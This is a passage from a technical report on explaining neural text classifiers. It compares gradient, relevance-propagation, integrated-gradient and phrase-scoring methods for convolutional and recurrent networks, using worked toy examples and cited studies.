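They also differ in which output they differentiate. In the two-word network, the derivative of the positive class's probability is about 0.2 (0.73 × 0.27) times the derivative of its score. This factor is the same for both words, so their ranking doesn't change. With more than two classes, the derivative of a probability also depends on the derivatives of the other classes' scores, and the ranking can change. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the top class's score with the training loss, which measures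 how far the prediction is from the correct label. Raising the correct class's score lowers the loss, so the signs can reverse. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* defines saliency with the class score but plots the derivative of the loss in its sentiment examples.

### The derivative as a sum over paths

The chain rule multiplies derivatives along each route from an input to the output and adds up the routes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as a sum over paths. If f is the function that each hidden unit applies to its total z, and f′ is the derivative of that function, then:

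derivative of the class score with respect to xᵢ = Σ over paths from xᵢ (product of edge weights × product of f′(z) at each hidden unit)

For ReLU, f′(z) is the gate, so the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ is the sum, over all paths from xᵢ to the output, of the product of the weights and gates on each path. Multiplying this derivative by xᵢ gives the gated path score. This holds for any number of layers, with or without biases, as long as no unit's total is exactly zero. Ancona and colleagues' formula covers fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers, but not units that multiply two computed values together.

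In the two-word network, the derivatives for "not good" are −5 for "not" and 3 for "good". The last row below gives the drop in the class score when a word is deleted. As before, the calculations on this network are original to this report.

| Measure | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | −5 | 6 |
| Score lost by deleting the word | −1 | 6 |

Gradient saliency ranks "not" first, while gradient times input ranks "good" first, even by absolute value. The network classified "not good" as positive, and gradient saliency shows that the score is most sensitive to "not", but it does not show that "not" counts against the positive class. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) makes the same point about the L1 and L2 norms in general, since neither can be negative.

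Dropping the input value also loses how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ is 100,000 dollars and x₂ is 1,000. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar is better spent on the second investment. But the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000. The derivatives are useful for deciding what to change, and the products of derivative and input for explaining where the total came from. Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attributions, although both concern a single prediction.

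Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient times input as a linear estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero. The estimate is exact for "good", because both gates stay open without it. For "not", the estimate has the right sign but is five times too large, because deleting that word closes the gate of unit 2.

Multiplying by the input also makes the scores depend on the choice of zero point for the embeddings. If we add 1 to every embedding in the two-word network, including the one for a missing word, and lower both hidden units' biases by 2 to compensate, every text keeps its class score and the derivatives are still −5 and 3. But the embeddings are now 2 and 3, so gradient times input changes from −5 and 6 to −10 and 9, and "not" now has the larger absolute value. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) lists insensitivity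 to such constant shifts among the properties an attribution method should have. Of the two methods, only gradient saliency has this property.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation seems to work quite differently, because its rule contains no derivatives. It starts with the class score and passes it backwards, and each unit shares what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its total. If aᵢ is the value of input or hidden unit i, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, the basic rule is:

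Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × aᵢwⱼᵢ / zⱼ

where zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwⱼₖ + bⱼ is the total in unit j, including its bias. Units that are off receive no relevance.

For "not good", units 1 and 2 contribute 3 and −2 to the class score of 1, and these contributions are their relevances. Unit 1's total of 3 is 1 from "not" and 2 from "good", so the words receive 1 and 2 from it. Unit 2's total of 1 is 3 from "not" and −2 from "good", so its relevance of −2 gives "not" 3 × (−2) = −6 and "good" (−2) × (−2) = 4. In total, "not" receives −5 and "good" receives 6, the same as gradient times input.

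Shrikumar and colleagues prove that this always happens when the units are piecewise linear, as ReLU units are, and the totals include the biases. They follow relevance through two consecutive layers. A hidden unit's value appears in the numerator when the unit receives relevance and in the denominator when it passes relevance on, so it cancels. The class score cancels in the same way at the top, which leaves the input's value and the edge weights along the path. A unit that is off passes on no relevance, just as its derivative of 0 would block the path.

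Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, prove the same result by induction, treating each bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. Suppose the relevance of every unit in one layer equals its hidden value aⱼ times dⱼ, the derivative of the class score with respect to that value. This is true for the class score itself, where the derivative is 1. In the layer below, the rule then gives:

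Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × (aⱼ / zⱼ) × dⱼ

For a ReLU unit, aⱼ / zⱼ equals the gate, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The sum is therefore the chain rule for the derivative with respect to aᵢ, so Rᵢ is again a value times its derivative. Repeating this step down to the input completes the proof.

The result depends on details of the rule, such as the small number ε that many versions add to the size of each denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues explain that ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradict each other. With ε = 1, an unrealistically large value, "not" gets −1.125 and "good" gets 1.75. Unit 2 loses half of its relevance on the way to the words because its inputs nearly cancel, while unit 1 loses a quarter. The difference can matter in real networks. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports that a version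 with ε worked better than gradient times input when researchers used explanations to train image classifiers to ignore backgrounds.

The treatment of biases also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that relevance propagation can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Their example uses these two networks:

first network = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

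second network = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. If the denominators leave out the biases, relevance propagation gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. If they include the biases, it gives 3 and −1 in both. The objection therefore applies only to the version without biases. The equivalence proofs use the version with biases, whose scores come from the derivative, although those scores add up to 2 and not to the output of 1.

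### Why tanh and sigmoid units differ

The equivalence requires aⱼ / zⱼ to equal the derivative of the unit's activation function. Ancona and colleagues show that for any activation function f, relevance propagation equals the input times a sum over paths in which f(z)/z replaces f′(z), if ε is negligible. For ReLU, f(z)/z and f′(z) are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. For tanh and the logistic sigmoid, they can differ greatly.

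| Total z | tanh: f(z)/z | tanh: f′(z) | Sigmoid: f(z)/z | Sigmoid: f′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 5.25 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.010 | 0.318 | 0.045 |

For tanh, the ratio tanh(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and the total z, because tanh(0) = 0, while the derivative is the slope at z alone. The two are close when z is small. When z is large, tanh is nearly flat there, so the derivative is almost zero, but the ratio is still substantial.

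If the two-word network used tanh, the class score for "not good" would be about −0.53. Relevance propagation would give "not" −4.24 and "good" 3.71, which add up to the score. Gradient times input would give "not" −2.51 and "good" 1.70, which add up to −0.81. Both methods give the words the same signs and order here, but the sizes differ, and only relevance propagation satisfies completeness.

The sigmoid is worse, because its value at zero is 0.5. The ratio of output to input becomes very large in magnitude near zero, and at z = −0.1 it is −4.75 even though the function is rising. A path through such a unit would have the wrong sign. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation did not produce meaningful attributions for sigmoid units, and they suspect that these large ratios concentrate the scores on a few inputs.

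Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoids this problem by comparing each unit with its value for a reference input. In Ancona and colleagues' version of the path formula, DeepLIFT replaces f′(z) with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its total. They prove that it matches relevance propagation when the reference is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0. If the units are also ReLUs, it matches gradient times input. Nielsen and colleagues' description of DeepLIFT as equivalent to gradient times input is therefore too broad.

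### Integrated gradients

A derivative can be zero even for an input that determined the result. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient saliency and gradient times input are both 0.

Integrated gradients, the straight-line path method described earlier, solves this problem. With x′ for the baseline, its formula is:

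attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is the whole change in the output, as completeness requires. In practice, a program evaluates the derivative at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output.

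For a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question needs, the method identified sensible phrases for numerical answers, such as "how many" and "total number". It also showed that the classifier treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which is a suspicious rule.

The baseline defines what it means for a word to be absent. Sundararajan and colleagues justify all-zero embeddings by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that a text of all-zero embeddings is not a valid input. Bastings and colleagues list other options, including the average embedding and the embeddings of special tokens for unknown or masked words. An explicit baseline solves the problem of shifted embeddings, because integrated gradients still gives −5 and 6 if the baseline moves by the same amount as the words.

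With a baseline of zero, a ReLU network without biases needs only one derivative. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this from the fact that multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α multiplies its output by α too. Moving along the line from zero to the input multiplies every hidden unit's total by the same positive number, so no gate opens or closes. The derivative is therefore the same at every point after zero, and its average is the derivative at the input:

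integrated gradients = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = gradient times input = gated path score

This holds even though the network is not linear, so Sarpong and Commey are too restrictive when they list gradient times input as complete only for linear models.

Hesse and colleagues suggest removing the biases from networks so that one backward pass can replace the 20 to 300 evaluations. They report that this had only a minor effect on accuracy in two application domains. For an existing classifier with biases, the two methods can give different attributions. In Lim and colleagues' small network from the previous section, gradient times input gave −2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives −1.2 and 3.2, because the gate of x₁ + x₂ − 4 stays closed for the first 80% of the line. These attributions add up to 2, the difference between the score of 3 and the baseline's score of 1.

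FullGrad, another method in Sarpong and Commey's survey, adds the contributions of the bias terms to gradient times input. Its total is therefore the class score, whereas integrated gradients sums to the difference between that score and the baseline's.

### Conductance

The same averaging can measure how much a hidden unit matters. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a unit's conductance as the part of integrated gradients that flows through it. By the chain rule, an input's derivative is a sum over the hidden units in any one layer. Keeping only the term for unit h gives:

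conductance of h = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of (∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂xᵢ) along the line

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the class score minus the baseline's score. Without the sum over i, the conductance formula gives the part of one word's attribution that passes through a given unit. For "not good" with a baseline of zero, "not" contributes 1 through unit 1 and −6 through unit 2, while "good" contributes 2 and 4. These are the four gated path scores. The units' conductances are 3 and −2, which add up to 1.

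Dhamdhere and colleagues object to using a unit's hidden value as its importance. A ReLU unit's value is never negative, but the unit can lower the class score. In the two-word network, the hidden values are 3 and 1, which don't show that unit 2 lowers the positive class score.

Multiplying the hidden value by the derivative of the score with respect to it restores the sign. In the two-word network this gives 3 and −2, the same as conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this product too, because it uses the derivative only at the actual input. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = 2x and the output is y, capped at 1. At x = 1 the output has reached the cap, so the derivative and the product are both 0. The conductance is 1, the full change in the output from a baseline of zero.

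The product can also be too large. In an example adapted from theirs, a hidden unit passes on x unchanged and the output is ReLU(x − 1). At x = 1.1, the output is 0.1, but the hidden value times the derivative is 1.1. The conductance is 0.1 because, as x increases from 0, the derivative is 0 until x reaches 1.

Their experiment supports the objection to hidden values more strongly than the objection to the product. They removed filters (units that score short windows of words) one at a time from a sentiment classifier and measured how its score changed on 100 texts. The average correlation with that change was 0.19 for hidden values, 0.88 for conductance and 0.99 for the hidden value times the derivative. They consider the last result partly an artifact, because removing a single filter is much like taking a derivative over a larger step. Even so, the product best predicted the effect of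 removing one filter while the rest of the network stayed the same.

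## Scoring phrases in convolutional classifiers

A convolutional text classifier computes its hidden values from short runs of words, so an explanation can score phrases directly. The standard design comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). Its hidden units are filters, each with weights for a window of a fixed number of words, such as three. The network applies the same weights to every window of that length in the text. As *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) explains, a text filter is as wide as an embedding, so it always covers whole words.

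A filter's response to a phrase is the weighted sum of the embeddings in that phrase's window, plus the filter's bias. Max-pooling keeps only the filter's largest response in the text. Applying ReLU to this response gives the filter's hidden value, so a text of any length has one hidden value per filter. The last layer multiplies the hidden values by edge weights to produce the class scores.

### A score for each phrase

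Let pⱼ be the hidden value of filter j, vⱼ the weight of its edge to the chosen class, and c the bias of the class score:

class score = Σⱼ vⱼ pⱼ + c

Each hidden value comes from a single window, so each term in the sum belongs to a single phrase. Adding up the terms that belong to a phrase gives its score:

phrase score = Σ vⱼ pⱼ over the filters whose largest response is to that phrase

*Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks* (dos Santos, Xiang and Zhou, 2015) used this calculation to find the three-word phrases that contributed most to identifying the relation between two nouns in a sentence. The phrase scores add up to the class score minus its bias, because each term is assigned to one phrase and contains its hidden value only once.

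Ties are an exception. If a phrase occurs twice in a text, both occurrences produce the same response, and a program that credits both in full will count the hidden value twice. To avoid this, the program must credit only one occurrence or split the credit between them.

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) left out the hidden values and summed only the edge weights vⱼ. A filter that barely responds to a phrase then counts as much as one that responds strongly. Rescaling a filter also changes these scores.

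A physician judged the phrases from this method informative for 36 of 100 predicted codes, the fewest of four methods. The comparison does not show whether the missing hidden values caused the low count, because the other methods did not explain the same classifier. The method with the highest count, 48, used no classifier and looked for phrases resembling the code's official description, so the ratings measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

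### Two filters and three words

An invented classifier has two filters, each covering two words, and its input is the text "not very good". The embeddings are 1 for "not", 1 for "very" and 2 for "good". Both classes have a bias of 0.5.

| Quantity | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the first and second word | 1 and 2 | 3 and −1 |
| Filter bias | −1 | 1 |
| Response to "not very" | 2 | 3 |
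| Response to "very good" | 4 | 2 |
| Hidden value | 4 | 3 |
| Edge weight to the positive class | 1 | −1 |
| Edge weight to the negative class | −1 | 2 |

Filter 1 responds most strongly to "very good", so this phrase scores 4 for the positive class and −4 for the negative class. Filter 2 responds most strongly to "not very", which scores −3 for the positive class and 6 for the negative class. The phrase scores add up to 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class. Adding each class's bias of 0.5 gives class scores of 1.5 and 2.5, so the network classifies the text as negative.

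### From phrases to words

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, divide the phrase scores among the words. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each filter and window, it calculates each word's share of the response. It multiplies the word's embedding by the filter's weights for that position, adds up the products, and divides by the response minus the filter's bias. For filter 1 and "very good", the shares are 1/5 = 0.2 for "very" and 4/5 = 0.8 for "good". For filter 2 and "not very", they are 3/2 = 1.5 for "not" and −1/2 = −0.5 for "very".
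2. It masks the responses that did not survive max-pooling by setting them to zero. Filter 1 keeps only its 4 for "very good", and filter 2 keeps only its 3 for "not very".
3. It multiplies each remaining response by the filter's edge weights to the classes. This gives each phrase a class contribution matrix with an entry for every filter and class. The matrix for "very good" has 4 and −4 for filter 1 and zeros for filter 2. The matrix for "not very" has zeros for filter 1 and −3 and 6 for filter 2. The algorithm ignores the bias of the class score.
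4. It multiplies the shares by these contributions and adds up the results for each word over all the filters and all the phrases that contain the word.

| Word | Value for the positive class | Value for the negative class |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1.5 × (−3) = −4.5 | 1.5 × 6 = 9 |
| "very" | 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2.3 | 0.2 × (−4) − 0.5 × 6 = −3.8 |
| "good" | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.8 × (−4) = −3.2 |
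| Total | 1 | 2 |

The word values have the same totals as the phrase scores, but adding up the values of the words in a phrase does not recover that phrase's score. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) scores phrases by adding up the relevance of their words. With the values above, that would give "not very" −2.2 and "very good" 5.5 for the positive class, instead of −3 and 4. The word "very" belongs to both phrases, so its whole value counts twice.

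Max-pooling acts as an extra gate here that leaves open only the paths through each filter's largest response. The gated path scores for the positive class are −3 for "not", 2 for "very" and 4 for "good". These add up to 3, and the filters' biases contribute the remaining −2. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm instead spreads each filter's bias over the words in proportion to their shares. The two methods would agree if the filters had no biases, but biases can change even the ranking of the words. For example, "not" has the largest absolute value in the table, but "good" has the largest gated path score.

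### Where the division breaks down

The first step divides by the response minus the bias, which can be close to zero even when the response is large. Suppose the two words in a window contribute 1.01 and −1, and the filter's bias is 1. The response is 1.01, but the denominator is only 0.01, so the shares are 101 and −100. With an edge weight of 1, the words receive scores of about 102 and −101. These scores still add up to 1.01, but each is 101 times the word's actual contribution.

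Cheng and colleagues avoid this by giving each of the n words a share of 1/n whenever the denominator is within a small number ε of zero. The two words would then receive 0.505 each, even though one raised the response and the other lowered it. A tiny change in an embedding can move the denominator across the ε threshold and switch the scores from one pair of values to the other.

A negative denominator reverses the signs of the shares. If the words contribute −3 and 2 and the bias is 2, the response is 1 and the denominator is −1. The first word lowered the response but gets a share of 3, while the second raised it and gets −2. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, describe the same problem in relevance propagation. Their example has contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1, which sum to −1, so the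 most negative contribution gets the largest share. They propose dividing instead by the sum of the absolute values, 7, which gives −0.43, 0.28, 0.14 and −0.14.

This corrects the signs but loses completeness, because the shares now add up to about −0.14 instead of 1. Gated path scores avoid both problems because they need no division, but they leave the filters' biases unassigned.

Cheng and colleagues tested the explanations on examples. Their classifier was more than 99% confident that "how long would it take to get from earth to mars ?" asks for a number, and they used the word values to trace this to "how long". Smaller values linked "it take" to questions about entities, and when they searched the training data, they found "what does it take to become a lawyer ?" labeled as an entity question. This is a useful way to find misleading training examples. They also judged their word values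 more precise than attention weights, but those weights came from a different, recurrent network, so the examples do not show which explanation was more faithful.

### What filters detect

In every text, a filter responds most strongly to some phrase, even if nothing in the text is relevant to it. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) calls a phrase deliberate if its filter responds strongly to it, and accidental if the filter's response to it is the largest only because the responses to all the other phrases are even lower. Six of the classifier's ten filters counted towards the negative class. In a review praising a product that "fits perfectly", two of these six responded most strongly to "good protection" and "looking and offers".

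To separate the two kinds, they assigned each filter to the class with its largest edge weight. They defined a threshold's purity as the proportion of the filter's hidden values at or above it that came from texts the network had placed in the filter's class. For each filter, they chose the lowest threshold with a purity of 0.75. In a classifier of film reviews, setting the values below these thresholds to zero removed about 44% of all hidden values, including 99.99% of one filter's values, yet accuracy rose slightly.

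Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that accidental phrases still influence the decision. They are right about individual predictions, because a hidden value below the threshold still adds vⱼpⱼ to the class score, and several such terms can change the predicted class when the scores are close. Accuracy can stay stable under thresholding even if individual predictions change, since some may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. An explanation that leaves out accidental phrases is exact only if the classifier itself uses the thresholds.

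Jacovi and colleagues also found that one filter can detect several families of phrases. They split a filter's score for a phrase into one number per word, the same numbers that Cheng and colleagues turn into shares. In a classifier of product reviews, the real phrase that scored highest on one filter was "still working perfect", at 6.42. Combining the highest-scoring word for each position gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0. Averaged over all the filters, the highest-scoring real phrases scored 30% less than the highest-scoring possible combinations.

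Different families of phrases that activate a filter rely on different word positions. A filter trained on business reviews responded to phrases such as "was super intriguing", in which the second and third words contributed most, and to phrases such as "go wrong when", in which the first two did. The second family made up 17% of the phrases above the threshold. It counts as positive because reviewers usually write "can't go wrong". A description of the filter based only on its strongest phrases could miss this family.

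The other reason is that some weights serve to exclude phrases. One filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 but "is not useful" only 2.86, because "extremely" contributed 3.24 and "not" −3.4. Jacovi and colleagues call phrases like "is not useful" negative n-grams (an n-gram is a run of n words). They found these by changing one word in a high-scoring phrase and looking for versions that fell below the threshold.

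### Text deconvolution saliency

Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018), in *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)*, score words with a different method, adapted from image recognition. It projects the filter responses from before max-pooling back through the filters' own weights. This gives every word a list of numbers as long as its embedding, and the word's score is the sum of that list.

The method has two weaknesses as an explanation of a class score. It includes responses that max-pooling discards, so it can highlight words that had no effect on the score. It also uses each filter's weights twice, once to compute the response and once to project it back, so multiplying a filter's weights by 3 multiplies its contribution to the attribution scores by 9.

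The original formula does not use the weights of the edges leading to the classes, so it cannot show which class a word supports. Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020), in *From text saliency to linguistic objects*, illustrate this with a classifier that identifies which American president gave a speech. "Poverty" had a high score in a speech by Donald Trump, although he used the word relatively rarely and it was much more typical of Lyndon Johnson. Their weighted version passes each word's projected numbers separately through the last two layers and gives a score for every class. In this version, "poverty" counted slightly against Trump.

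The weighted scores still lack completeness. The formula adds the layers' biases again for every word, and it applies ReLU to each word separately, while the network applies it to the sum over all words.

Evidence for methods based on filter responses comes mostly from examples and averages. *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP* (Koupaee and Wang, 2018) compared filter responses with gradient saliency in a network whose filters each cover one word. Both methods ranked the parts of speech in nearly the same order, with adjectives, adverbs and nouns first for sentiment. These rankings are averages over whole test sets, so the two methods could still disagree about which adjective mattered in a given review.

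### What max-pooling hides

A phrase score gives no information about which phrase would produce a filter's largest response if the scored phrase were removed. In the example with two filters, deleting "good" leaves only the window "not very". The hidden value of filter 1 falls from 4 to 2, its response to "not very", rather than to 0. The positive class score falls by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, although "very good" had a phrase score of 4. For each filter, the effect of losing a phrase depends on the gap between the filter's largest and second-largest responses. Deleting a word can also bring its neighbours together in a new window with an even larger response.

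If a review says "very good" twice, deleting one occurrence may change nothing, since the other produces the same hidden value. A test that deletes one phrase at a time would then score both occurrences as unimportant, even though the classifier relies on the phrase.

Derivatives don't identify the runner-up either. Arras and colleagues describe how relevance propagation assigns all the relevance in max-pooling to the largest response, just as backpropagation passes it the whole gradient. A word that appears only in runner-up phrases therefore has a gradient saliency of zero. Listing the runner-up and its response beside each phrase would show how replaceable the phrase was, with almost no extra computation, because the forward pass has already computed every response.

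Average pooling, which *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes as the second most common kind, lets every window contribute to the class score. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) uses k-max pooling, which keeps the k largest responses of each filter instead of only the largest, as max pooling does. In a network with a single filter layer, the phrase score would then include every response that pooling keeps.

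The explanation can also omit negated phrases. In "is not useful", the word "not" may lower a filter's response so much that max-pooling keeps a different phrase. The word then affects the class score by preventing a larger hidden value, but the explanation leaves it out. Jacovi and colleagues therefore suggest marking negative n-grams in the text alongside the phrases that passed their thresholds.

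Newer classifiers make it harder to tell where a phrase's influence comes from. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, applied filters to embeddings from BERT, which already depend on the surrounding words. They trained the classifier to predict which posts censors had removed from the Chinese social network Weibo. The filter with the largest edge weight responded most strongly to phrases containing "Wuhan Institute of Virology". Phrase scores in such a classifier are still additive, but part of a phrase's score may come from words outside the filter's window, and the highlighted phrase alone doesn't show how much.

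## Scoring phrases in recurrent classifiers

A recurrent classifier keeps a list of values, called the hidden state, and updates it at each word using that word and the previous state. After the last word, it multiplies the final hidden state by edge weights to get the class scores. Unlike a convolutional filter's response, every value in the final hidden state can depend on the whole text, so no term in a class score belongs to a single phrase.

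The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, also keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state, and controls it with gates. Unlike a ReLU gate, an LSTM gate can have any value between 0 and 1. For word t, the network computes:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the cell state, h the hidden state and g the new information, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i how much new information is added, and the output gate o how much of the result reaches the hidden state. The gates and g all depend on the current word and the previous hidden state. Both states start at 0, and each position in the lists has its own gate values.

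Substituting the first equation into itself gives the cell state after three words:

c₃ = f₃ f₂ i₁ g₁ + f₃ i₂ g₂ + i₃ g₃

Each word's term is multiplied by the forget gates of all later words, so a single gate close to 0 erases almost everything before it.

### Word scores with and without forgetting

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, derived two word scores from these equations. Let w be the row of weights into the chosen class and n the number of words. The cell-difference score measures how much the cell state changed when the network read word j:

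cell-difference score = w · [oₙ × (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))]

When we add up the scores of all the words, every intermediate tanh(cⱼ) cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only tanh(cₙ) − tanh(c₀) remains. Since c₀ is 0, the total is w · [oₙ × tanh(cₙ)] = w · hₙ, which is the class score.

This score credits a word with its full change to the cell state even if a later gate erased that change. The cell-decomposition score replaces cⱼ with sⱼ, the part of it that survives to the end:

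sⱼ = cⱼ × fⱼ₊₁ × … × fₙ

cell-decomposition score = w · [oₙ × (tanh(sⱼ) − tanh(sⱼ₋₁))]

These scores also add up to the class score, because s₀ is 0 and sₙ equals cₙ. Murdoch and Szlam write both versions as factors whose product is the exponential of the class score, and taking logarithms gives the sums above.

A hypothetical LSTM with a single cell shows the difference. Its input is "good but slow", its final output gate is 0.5, and its class weight is 2.

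| | "good" | "but" | "slow" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | – | 0.25 | 0.5 | |
| New information, i × g | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | |
| Cell state afterwards | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | |
| Cell-difference score | 0.66 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Cell-decomposition score | 0.10 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.29 |

The word "but" erases three quarters of the information "good" added and adds none of its own. The cell-decomposition score correctly shows that little of "good" survived, yet it assigns "but" a score of zero. Deleting "but" while leaving the other gates unchanged raises the class score from −0.29 to 0. Like gated path scores, the cell-decomposition score treats the gates as fixed, so it omits a word's influence on them.

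Murdoch and Szlam found that the cell-difference score highlighted many irrelevant words. For a question about the actors in the film "West is West", the cell-decomposition score picked out "it stars" and the name of the actor Aqib Khan, while the cell-difference score fluctuated from word to word. The LSTM itself answered 80.1% of such film questions correctly. Simple rules built from high-scoring phrases answered 74.3% correctly with cell-decomposition scores, 69.4% with cell-difference scores and 57.4% with gradient scores.

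### An additive formula for phrases

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, apply the same idea directly to the hidden state. They start from an update rule that several recurrent networks share:

hₜ = αₜ × hₜ₋₁ + new information from word t

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM with only one state, follows this rule exactly, and α is one of its gates. The score of word t is the information it added, multiplied by all the later values of α:

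word score = w · [(hₜ − αₜ × hₜ₋₁) × αₜ₊₁ × … × αₙ]

For a phrase that runs from word p to word r, the formula is:

phrase score = w · [(hᵣ − αₚ × … × αᵣ × hₚ₋₁) × αᵣ₊₁ × … × αₙ]

The round brackets contain the state at the end of the phrase minus what remains of the state from before the phrase. The factors after the brackets account for forgetting during the rest of the text.

An LSTM does not fit the rule because it applies a tanh to its cell state when computing its hidden state. Du and colleagues ignore the tanh and use αₜ = fₜ × oₜ / oₜ₋₁. The word scores still add up to the class score, but this completeness is no evidence that the approximation is good. The intermediate terms cancel for any values of α, even α = 1, which leaves out forgetting altogether.

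In their deletion test, they took 142 film reviews made of two parts joined by "but", removed the part with the higher score, and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. For the LSTM, the average fall was 0.318 with their method, 0.207 with α = 1, and 0.253 with integrated gradients, the best of the other methods. For the GRU, their method was barely ahead of gradient times input, at 0.311 against 0.301.

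They also checked whether a positive adjective, such as "refreshing", scored higher than a negative one in the same text, such as "ridiculous". Their method got between 84% and 93% of the pairs right across three kinds of network and two datasets. Gradient saliency got between 27% and 58%, but its scores have no sign, so the comparison is not very informative.

An LSTM was 99.97% confident that a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and "terribly" had the highest score for that class. When Du and colleagues replaced the word with "extremely", the prediction changed to positive with 81% confidence. Replacing "extremely" with "terribly" in two positive reviews turned both predictions negative.

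Products of later gates also appear in newer recurrent models such as Mamba. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) write a whole Mamba layer as a matrix that multiplies the inputs and whose entries depend on the text. An earlier version covered only the recurrent part of the layer. Adding the layer's other gates and its convolution improved the explanations in perturbation tests on language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters.

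### Why adding word scores fails

Du and colleagues motivate their phrase formula with the sentence "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", in which "not" reverses the effect of "dislike". But their phrase score is exactly the sum of the word scores, because the states inside the phrase cancel when the word scores are added. The score therefore gives the total for "not dislike", but not how much of it came from combining the two words.

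In the two-word network, "not" alone has a class score of −5 and "good" alone has 2, for a sum of −3. "Not good" scores 1, so the interaction between the words adds 1 − (−3) = 4. Gradient times input assigns −5 to "not" and 6 to "good", which includes the whole interaction. Someone who saw only these two scores could not tell that "good" scores 2 by itself.

In real classifiers, the interaction can change the sign of a word's contribution. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, give the example "used to be my favorite" from a negative review. "Favorite" is usually a strongly positive word, but four existing methods scored it as neutral or negative in this phrase. Those scores may correctly describe the word's effect there, but they don't show that the network recognised a positive word and then reversed it.

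### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues therefore calculate a score for each phrase separately. Their method, contextual decomposition, repeats the LSTM's forward pass but keeps every state in two parts:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

The hidden state is the sum of two parts, β and γ. The part β comes from the phrase alone, and γ contains everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The cell state is split the same way. After the last word, the phrase score is w · βₙ, where w is the output weight vector for the class. Adding w · γₙ gives the class score.

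To keep the parts separate, the method has to divide the output of each non-linear function among the terms that went into it. A gate applies a sigmoid to a sum of up to four terms, which come from the current word, the previous β, the previous γ and the bias. The method adds the terms one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over the possible orders. For tanh and two terms, the share of y₁ is:

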